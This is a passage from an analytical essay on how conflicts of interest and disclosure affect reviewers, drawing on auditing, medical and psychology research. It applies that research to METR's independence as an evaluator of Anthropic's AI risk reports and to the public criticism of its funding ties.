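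The gap was smaller on the other test, the Static-99R, which is more structured and leaves less to the expert's judgment. A later study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, found that allegiance affects how experts handle evidence only in some cases. Allegiance may be more likely when the evidence has no blatant flaws, perhaps because obvious flaws leave experts on both sides less room to disagree.

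For AI incidents, this suggests being more careful with a reviewer's interpretations than with its counts. Counting the automated actions in the July attack on Hugging Face took relatively little judgment. Inferring the agents' goals from written reasoning took much more, so a reviewer's loyalties could more easily affect the answer.

### Industry-sponsored drug studies

Medicine offers evidence from many more studies, although researchers did not assign the sponsors at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.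 Their conclusions also matched their own results less often, so some of the bias may lie in how authors describe what they found.

Lundh and colleagues then checked whether the sponsored studies had worse methods. Sponsored studies did no worse on standard risk-of-bias measures, such as how a trial allocated patients to treatments, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Poor scores on these measures therefore can't explain the gap.

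A study can follow good procedures and still favour its sponsor. A drug company might compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, for example, or publish only the trials that went well. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising. A reader who finds nothing wrong with a report's methods should still ask who chose the question and whether any results went unpublished.

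The risk ratio is only a loose guide to the chance of bias. If half of the studies without industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions, about 67% of sponsored studies would do so. If bias explained the whole difference, about a third of sponsored studies would have reached favourable conclusions whatever the evidence, well below the 87% implied by the cancer-drug figures that Goldman cites. If 60% of the studies without industry sponsors were favourable instead, the same risk ratio would imply a figure of about half. Anyone who borrows a number from medicine should therefore use a wide range.

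### Credit ratings and the case for reputation

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid agencies to rate the bundles. Scholl's opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* explains that if an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the rating would have lost market share immediately, while any penalty for lax ratings was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

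Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's internal monitoring team judged bundled debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake, which a fixed difference in rating methods would not explain.

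Some economists argue, however, that reputation keeps auditors honest. An audit is worth buying only if outsiders trust it, so an auditor with many clients could lose far more from one scandal than it gains by pleasing one client.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied financially distressed American companies to see whether auditors that earned more from non-audit services were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the coming year. They found no significant link between these opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. Their explanation was that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the benefit of keeping a client happy.

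This is evidence against the idea that larger fees make auditors more lenient, though Moore and colleagues list studies on both sides and call the link between consulting fees and biased audits controversial. But DeFond and colleagues studied only auditors whom the clients had chosen and paid. If being hired by the client makes every auditor somewhat lenient, comparing larger and smaller fees would not reveal it. The Gujarat experiment included auditors whom the plants had not hired, and their reports were much more accurate.

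Reputation is also a slow check on auditors. Scholl notes that Arthur Andersen's customers abandoned it after the Enron scandal, by which time the harm had already occurred. The firm's senior managers had overruled the Enron recommendations of its internal professional standards group. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Moore and colleagues doubt that such distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh the immediate rewards of a good relationship with a client.

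The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion the auditor needs. Investors want accurate ratings, so an agency that investors pay benefits from being known as strict. In Gujarat the plants were the customers, and an auditor could win business by being known as lenient. Even there, another study by Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Reputation probably helps mainly against errors that outsiders can eventually expose, and less against slightly generous judgments that nobody can ever prove wrong.

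Researchers disagreed about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Nelson, an accounting scholar, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the rules. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Seven years later, the Gujarat results strengthened the case for reform, although they concerned pollution, where an inspector can go back and measure again.

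### What carries over to AI reviewers

AI companies have even more control over their reviewers than Gujarat's factories had. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading developers largely decide what reviewers assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Anthropic chose Accenture as its reviewer and pays for its work, as factories did with their auditors under the old Gujarat system.

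METR has changed one part of the arrangement by refusing payment. Duflo and colleagues changed several parts at once, so their results can't show how much that one change achieves alone. Their reasoning suggests that refusing payment would not be enough, because a company could still invite someone more lenient next time. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would have the same problem if companies could still choose their evaluators.

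Research on AI auditing has mostly borrowed its evidence from other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines audits in nine industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. It describes auditors chosen by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection", whereas auditors appointed by a public body have to show quality to be chosen again. These descriptions are based on existing auditing research, and the paper did not measure how well the audits worked. It usefully applies that research to AI, but it isn't separate evidence that company-chosen AI reviewers are biased.

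The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on measurement. An engineering college can return to a factory and take another water sample, but nobody can check in the same way whether the catastrophic risk from a model was low. Spot checks could still work for narrower claims. A second team could rerun some of the first reviewer's tests, or reread a random sample of the transcripts behind the reviewer's conclusions. The company would have to give that team access, so the company would also have some influence over the check.

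There are only a few leading AI companies, so reviewers could face stronger pressure to be lenient than auditors did in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms served hundreds of plants. But METR's donors and readers presumably want accurate reports, so if METR became known for leniency, it would lose support that Gujarat's audit firms never needed. It is unclear which pressure is stronger.

No published experiment appears to have compared AI reviewers chosen by a company with reviewers assigned by someone else. There seems to be no record of how often each kind clears a system that later proves unsafe. Researchers could fairly easily copy the forensic experiment by giving AI evaluators the same transcripts, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and comparing their conclusions.

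Until someone does this, any figure for bias in AI reviews has to come from other fields. The Gujarat ratio of 1.5 is a reasonable low estimate of the bias in a favourable finding when the company chose the reviewer, paid for the work and could replace it, and nobody rechecked the results. It probably overstates the bias in METR's reviews, because METR takes no fees and has published findings its hosts would not have welcomed.

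## What disclosing a conflict does to reviewers and readers

Reviewers usually disclose conflicts of interest that they can't or won't give up. METR told readers about its free computing credits and one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that conflict-of-interest policies differ widely but nearly all rely on disclosure.

Supporters of disclosure argue that readers who know about a conflict can discount a finding for themselves, and that people who would have to declare a conflict may decide to avoid it. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain writes that the discounting argument holds only if readers can estimate how far the conflict has changed the advice and correct for that change, and if the disclosure does no harm of its own. Experiments have found problems with all three conditions.

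### Advisers who had to admit a conflict

The best-known experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), used jars of coins. The researchers recruited 147 students and made some of them estimators, who had to guess how much money was in each of six jars after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

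Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and a note told the estimator so. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups were told this, in a note in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
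|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed when their conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't, although the advice had risen by $4, and this extra discounting was not statistically significant. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more, though both differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

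Nearly everyone in the experiment guessed too low, including advisers with no reason to mislead, so inflated advice sometimes moved guesses closer to the truth. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right. But individual guesses in that group were so scattered that its typical error was still the largest of the three groups.

Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the campus, where guesses were better to begin with. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,000 if they did not have to disclose it and $255,000 if they did. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly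 more after a disclosure, and discounting made their guesses more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as before, so the extra discounting did not make up for the worse advice.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosure made the advice worse. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect a warned reader to discount their number, so they raise it in advance. The second is moral licence, in which advisers who would normally hold back out of concern for the reader feel free to exaggerate more once the reader has been warned. The coin-jar results fit both explanations. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines the two mechanisms in further studies and treats both as ways that disclosure can backfire.

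In an AI review, a reviewer who expects readers to distrust praise for the company might leave out a caveat to make the praise sound firmer. Another reviewer might feel that disclosing the conflict has settled the matter and press less hard on a borderline finding, without intending to influence anyone. Readers would find this lack of pressure harder to notice than the missing caveat.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several, including one where advisers built reputations and readers learned the true values after each round, and another where readers could choose to penalise bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these designs made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any advice outside it was plainly a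 lie, and in the penalty experiment the system then punished the liar automatically. Real conflicts more often produce bias that the adviser isn't aware of, on questions where nobody can prove the adviser wrong.

If they are right, disclosure should restrain AI reviewers most on claims that someone can later check, such as how many agents took part in an attack. It should restrain them less when they judge that catastrophic risk is low, because a wide range of answers is defensible, as it was with the coin jars.

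The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. In *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, a workshop report from the National Academies (2023), the psychologist Sunita Sah explains that disclosure increased bias in a financial setting, where people expect advisers to put themselves first, but reduced it in a medical setting, where the norm is to put patients first. Sah thinks that disclosure reminds advisers of whatever norm they already have. Cain and Banker dispute this, because in some of Sah's experiments the medical advisers also had less room to deny that their advice was bad. AI evaluation is a young field, and it is hard to say which norm a disclosure would remind evaluators of.

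### When a reviewer can refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can choose to avoid a conflict, which the advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not do.

The first experiment repeated the earlier result with a new task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled. Advisees saw only nine dots and had to guess how many were filled in the whole grid. Advisees earned $5 for coming within ten, while their advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advice was on average 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it. Advisees trusted the advice less when the conflict was disclosed, rating it 3.0 out of 5 instead of 3.5, but their guesses were still 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 without disclosure.

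In the next experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the advisee was accurate, which removed the conflict, and $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose the conflict. When they knew that the advisee would find out, only 33% did. The average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed within ten dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most of them gave an ethical reason for refusing.

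A third experiment, with 248 university alumni, had similar results. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 39% without disclosure, about 24% when disclosure was optional, and 16% when it was compulsory. When disclosure was optional, every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it. Advisees would have learned if an adviser had kept quiet.

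In the second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein found no sign that disclosure worsened the advice of advisers who had chosen the conflict. They suggest that moral licence may work only for people who can tell themselves they had no choice. But only 17 advisers in that experiment both chose the conflict and had to disclose it, which is too few to settle the question.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. Sah and Loewenstein expected disclosure to deter large conflicts more than small ones, because a paid holiday damages a doctor's reputation more than a free pen does. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes studies of American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. The federal law of 2012 barely changed the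 average payment, but the money went to fewer doctors in larger sums. Disclosure seems to have deterred the doctors who had the least money at stake. Legislators did not pass these laws at random, so other changes may have contributed.

Disclosure is more likely to help when an AI reviewer can avoid the conflict. Accenture could have turned down Anthropic's evaluation work or given up its joint business group with the company, and a duty to declare such ties might persuade another firm to do so. METR can refuse fees but not access, so its dependence on access is closer to the unavoidable conflict in the coin-jar experiment. Dependence on access is the most common conflict among AI reviewers, and disclosure is least likely to help with it.

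### How much readers discount

Even a blunt warning may not protect readers from a misleading number. Cain's dissertation reports a small experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the size of the American population. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that the person wanted a low one, and others that the suggestion was random. The suggestions pulled answers strongly up or down, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

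Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. Cain and Banker explain that after an adviser admits a conflict, rejecting the advice can look like an accusation. The pressure eases when people can ignore the advice in private. Readers of a published incident review can ignore it privately, so the effect probably matters more for a regulator or journalist who deals with the reviewer in person.

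Disclosing company funding can lead professionally trained readers to discount even rigorous research. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no outside body had paid for it. The physicians recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs from better trials, but they also marked trials down for company funding. According to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012), they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded trial with the same methods. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians marked down high-quality and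 low-quality studies by a similar amount.

This worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. Jeffrey Drazen, editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, went further in an editorial called "Believe the data", arguing that the quality of the information in the full study report should decide how a trial affects medical practice. He also pointed out that NIH-funded researchers have incentives too, such as promotion and recognition (quoted in Pharma Marketing Network's *Physicians’ Healthy Skepticism About Pharma-Funded Research*). If so, NIH trials are not a neutral baseline, and some of the gap may come from readers trusting them too much.

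A physician writing on the journal's blog disagreed. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) argues that a trial involves far more decisions than a summary or even a full article can report. For example, a company can switch the outcome it measures, and the published study will still look randomised, blinded and large.

The blog's argument is stronger, because visibly poor methods did not explain why the company-sponsored studies in Lundh and colleagues' review were more favourable.

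Drazen's advice is still right in one respect, because some methods limit what a sponsor can influence. If researchers publicly commit to their outcome measures before a trial begins, the sponsor can't quietly swap them afterwards, so readers should discount the result less than they would for a company-funded trial without that commitment.

Peer reviewers at a medical journal did not give papers lower ratings when they saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that covered 1,480 real manuscripts and 838 reviewers. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the statements and others did not. Average ratings were 2.74 out of 5 with the statements and 2.70 without. Papers whose authors had declared a conflict scored 2.96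 when reviewers knew about it and 2.85 when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

Of the reviewers who received the information and answered a follow-up survey, 78% remembered seeing it, so most had not simply overlooked it. Reviewers said conflicts were important and they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given without the statement, or with it, their scores barely changed. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers what to do with a declared conflict, for example whether to recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert.

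The trial was large enough to rule out any change in reviewers' ratings that would normally sway an editor's decision. Its evidence on commercial funding is weaker. Only 115 of the manuscripts reported such funding, so the trial could have missed a modest drop in ratings for those papers.

The setting may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Kesselheim's physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were testing how funding affected their judgment. They read several summaries with different funders, which made the funder hard to miss. John and colleagues suggest that doctors in such studies may also give the answer they think is expected. The reviewers in John and colleagues' study worked on one full manuscript at a time. Two other randomised studies, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial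 results*, with Dutch psychiatrists, and *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, with general practitioners, also used summaries and found little or no effect. When a conflict statement is one detail among many, expert readers probably discount the findings too little more often than too much.

Someone who sees a headline about an AI review's company-funded evaluator may dismiss a careful report, while someone who reads the whole report may pass over the disclosure in a footnote.

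### What a disclosure needs to contain

Readers who learn only that a conflict exists can't judge how much to discount the verdict. Knowing a donor's name, for example, does little to help them estimate how likely it is that the conflict determined the verdict.

The first report from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI shows what many disclosures leave out. The General Assembly set up the panel of forty experts to report on where scientists agree and disagree about AI. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it did not give amounts, separate money from help in kind, state any conditions or include declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the report in July 2026 in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They stress that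 these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence.

A disclosure that readers can use would cover four things:

- **Amount.** Readers need the value of money and help in kind, preferably compared with the reviewer's budget. METR's dollar estimate of its free computing credits is more useful than a statement that OpenAI provided support.
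- **Conditions.** Readers need to know what the reviewer agreed to in return, and what could bring the support to an end. A grant that the donor has already paid in full gives it less of a hold than one that comes up for renewal after the report.
- **Vetoes.** Readers need to know who could change, delay or stop which parts of the work. The National Academies' report describes a study that found a generic thyroid drug equivalent to the branded one. The researchers had to withdraw their paper from a journal at the last minute because their contract gave the sponsor final approval, although it did eventually appear.
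- **What the reviewer did about it.** *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, asks authors to describe any steps they took to stop a conflict from influencing the work. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, which covers systematic reviews, gives the example of barring a reviewer from assessing the risk of bias in a study that the same person had written.

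Disclosures need to include details of any safeguards against funders' influence. Sah told the National Academies' workshop about a hospital that had companies pay into a central fund so that doctors would not depend on any one of them. After a doctor received a grant, the hospital revealed which company had provided the money and had the doctor write a thank-you note. A disclosure that mentioned only the central fund would have been accurate but misleading, because the doctors knew which company had funded them.

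Yes-or-no questions cause a similar problem, as with the checklist that recorded a "No" for the METR evaluator's job talks.

Other international bodies differ in how much they disclose about members' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee that can remove members from decisions they have a stake in. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

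Even when panel members fully declare their conflicts, readers also need to know where the panel's evidence came from and how the panel allowed for its source. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. A panel whose members had no conflicts could have relied on the same evidence.

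Their article discloses at the end that Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their research group receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Like the panel, they give no amounts. The omission matters less in their case because anyone can check their main complaint by looking for the missing figures in the panel's report.

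METR's footnote about the July attack reveals more than most disclosures, because the investigators admitted both that they had a conflict and that it had affected their judgment calls. To correct for that effect, a reader would also need to know which passages it changed and whether it made them milder.

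## Whether a critic's interests count against the critic's argument

A critic's interests matter when the critic asks readers to take their word for something, but those interests don't affect whether an argument that readers can check is sound. Exposing a critic's undisclosed conflict of interest is therefore not enough reason to reject everything the critic said, even though that is usually the accuser's aim.

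In September 2026, after Amodei suggested METR as an outside evaluator for Anthropic, critics argued publicly that METR was too close to Anthropic to do the job.

### Three views about motives

Many logic textbooks teach that motives are irrelevant to an argument. In *Introduction to Logic*, Irving Copi wrote that a speaker's character has no logical bearing on whether what they say is true. On this view, asking who paid for an argument is a way of avoiding it. Drazen similarly advised doctors to believe the data in a drug trial.

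Others treat motives as evidence about whether to trust anyone who asks to be believed. Goldman's *Experts* discusses people who have to choose between two experts but can't follow either one's reasoning. He thinks they can reasonably consider the experts' interests, along with their track records and what other experts think of them.

The strictest view is that people should ignore whatever an interested party says. English courts applied this view to witnesses until 1843, generally barring anyone with a financial stake in a case from testifying in it. The Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) took a similar view of METR in a post on X, arguing that its funding depends on Anthropic's success, so nobody can trust it to assess Anthropic's models or AI in general.

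Supporters of exclusion can point out that bias is hard to detect and that a simple rule saves everyone from looking for it. But exclusion also throws away evidence that nobody else can supply, which is partly why Parliament abolished the old rule for witnesses.

Counting people's interests against them makes more sense when appointing people than when judging their arguments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Such a rule does little harm if other qualified people are available. But a mistake in a risk report is still a mistake if a shareholder finds it.

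### Arguments and testimony

Readers can test an argument's premises and conclusion without knowing who wrote it. When they accept testimony, they rely on the speaker's word about such things as what the speaker saw, which records the speaker chose to read or what the speaker left out.

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about the danger of AI automating research and development. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before fully automating it. Anyone can read the section and decide whether that criticism is fair, and it would be just as fair if Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had made it.

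Readers can't see most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Since readers can't choose among those interpretations themselves, they have to trust METR's choice, so its ties to Anthropic matter much more here than in May.

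Whether a claim counts as an argument or testimony also depends on the reader. A statistician can check how METR estimated the pace of progress from published scores. Someone without that training has to rely on METR's word or another expert's, even if METR has published every number.

Authors also vouch, at least implicitly, that they have not left out anything important. A company could publish an accurate list of a rival's security failures but omit the rival's fixes. Knowing the company's motive would help readers see what kind of fact to look for, in this case the missing fixes, but it would not be a reason to doubt the failures on the list.

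Motives are also useful for deciding what to check first. Reviewers don't have time to verify every claim about an AI incident, so it makes sense to start with the claims that most benefit whoever made them.

### When a personal attack is fair

Logicians call an attack on a speaker an *ad hominem* argument. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton treats such attacks as moves in a discussion that can be fair or unfair. An attack may justify questioning the speaker or giving their word less weight, but it usually becomes a fallacy when the attacker treats it as a refutation of the speaker's argument.

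In one of Walton's examples, a woman argues that people exaggerate the damage from acid rain, and her opponent accuses her of bias by pointing out that she is a coal executive. Her job is a fair reason to ask whether she has considered both sides, especially if she hid it. But it doesn't show that the damage is worse than she claims.

Textbooks often call this a circumstantial *ad hominem*. Walton prefers to keep that term for cases where people's actions conflict with their arguments. In his standard example, a parent tells a child about the evidence that smoking causes disease, and the child replies that the parent smokes. The child can fairly ask whether the parent believes the advice, but would be wrong to dismiss the evidence, which is as strong as before.

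The inconsistency also has to be real. Walton discusses an old example in which a critic accuses a hunter of cruelty for killing animals for fun, and the hunter asks why the critic eats meat. Eating meat isn't the same as killing for fun, so the critic can consistently do one and condemn the other.

A *tu quoque* ("you too") is an accusation made in reply to a matching one. It is a bad defence, because the accuser's guilt doesn't make the accused innocent. It can be a fair reply to someone who claims to be better than the accused or wants a rule to apply only to others.

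Walton also discusses "poisoning the well", a phrase from the English priest John Henry Newman. In 1864 Newman complained that Charles Kingsley, who had accused the Catholic clergy of not valuing truth, had left him no way to defend himself. Anyone who believed Kingsley would take Newman's denial as another lie. Such an accusation is unfair even if the accuser is sincere, because no answer could count against it.

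### What ties METR to Anthropic

Two days after Amodei's proposal, Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked for a Congressional investigation. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the post soon had nearly 5 million views, though Protos had not verified its claims. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

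Bass starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic and gave his shares to a foundation, which Bass identifies as Good Ventures. Bass says Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of AI safety organisations that includes METR. He argues that METR would lose much of its funding if Anthropic failed, so it can't risk damaging the company. He adds that the same donors support the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI, and that the alarming articles it funds create demand for METR's work.

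Some of this is on the public record.

| Alleged tie | What is documented | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | Anthropic gives METR free access to models | Any fee or donation, which METR denies accepting |
| METR's staff have personal ties to Anthropic | METR has disclosed close relationships with AI company staff and one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic | That these ties changed a finding |
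| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz has confirmed it | The size of the holding |
| The same foundation funds METR | A related grant-maker supported METR's parent organisation by 2022 | Any current funding |
| Other METR donors have invested in Anthropic | People behind two METR funders invested in 2021 | Whether they still own shares |
| The same donors pay for alarming journalism | Coefficient Giving, which works with Good Ventures, gave Tarbell $3.7 million | That donors influence the articles, which Tarbell denies |

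Bass overstates the size of the holding. Protos reports that Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Bass says the stake is worth "more than $7.7 billion", treating the top of the estimate as a minimum. He also says it makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, but the foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't mention Anthropic by name.

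The link between the foundation and METR is the weakest. METR names many of its supporters on its website, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. But the list is incomplete, and it includes funds that pool money from many donors. By 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had also recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

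Other donors have a more direct link to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as another investor. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn. METR doesn't say how much either contributed. The general charge that METR has donors with a financial interest in Anthropic is therefore more plausible than Bass's specific version.

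METR has personal ties to Anthropic, but also to Anthropic's competitors. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main competitors. Infobae found no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

### METR's reply

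METR refuses payment from AI companies, and says it also accepts no money from their executives and no donations that frontier AI company employees make or direct. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies, and states that it aims for broad and independent funding.

If METR follows these rules, Bass is wrong to say it is on Anthropic's payroll. But the rules as METR summarises them cover AI companies and their employees and don't mention outside investors, so a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares could still donate to METR.

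METR refuses company fees, which makes it more dependent on donors. Some of the people willing to pay for research on AI catastrophes probably invested in Anthropic because its founders shared their concerns. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead for paying evaluators fairly, which reduces dependence on donors but creates a conflict over fees.

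METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the share of its income that comes from donors with a stake in companies it reviews. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR could easily do without Anthropic's investors if they accounted for 2% of that, but losing them would be a serious threat if they accounted for 60%, even if none of them ever asked for a favour.

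Bass also accuses METR of exaggerating the dangers of AI to increase demand for its work. METR does have some interest in demand for evaluations. It earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, a regulator, and would probably get more work if governments required outside reviews.

An interest in creating demand for regulation would push METR towards alarming findings, while a wish to protect Anthropic's share price would push it towards reassuring ones. METR could have both biases, but Bass can then explain any result, reading a mild report as protecting Anthropic and a harsh one as creating demand for regulation. He could avoid poisoning the well by saying in advance what METR would have to publish to change his mind.

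### METR's record on Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Some of its reviews have been fairly mild. One found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on sabotage risk clearly (METR, March 2026).

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development, but METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to be much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

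METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote a second review based on the changes it expected. In that review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still faulted the company for overlooking AI's potential to speed up research before full automation. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original. If METR had mainly wanted to please Anthropic, it could have published only the second.

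The May review is good evidence against the claim that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. It is weaker evidence about whether METR would publish something that seriously hurt the company. Criticism of a staff survey is embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't delay a product or worry investors, especially since METR agreed that the risk was very low.

In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for Anthropic's mid-July models. METR has not yet published a finding that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use, but there may have been no such model.

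Anthropic also had some control over what became public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed their October review. They said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions, but outsiders can't verify this.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is hard to classify as for or against the company's interests. It supports the worry that AI is advancing too fast. But ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is improving its models faster. Barnes herself apparently pointed out, in an online comment about Anthropic's Mythos model, that the company had an obvious commercial reason to play up what its models could do.

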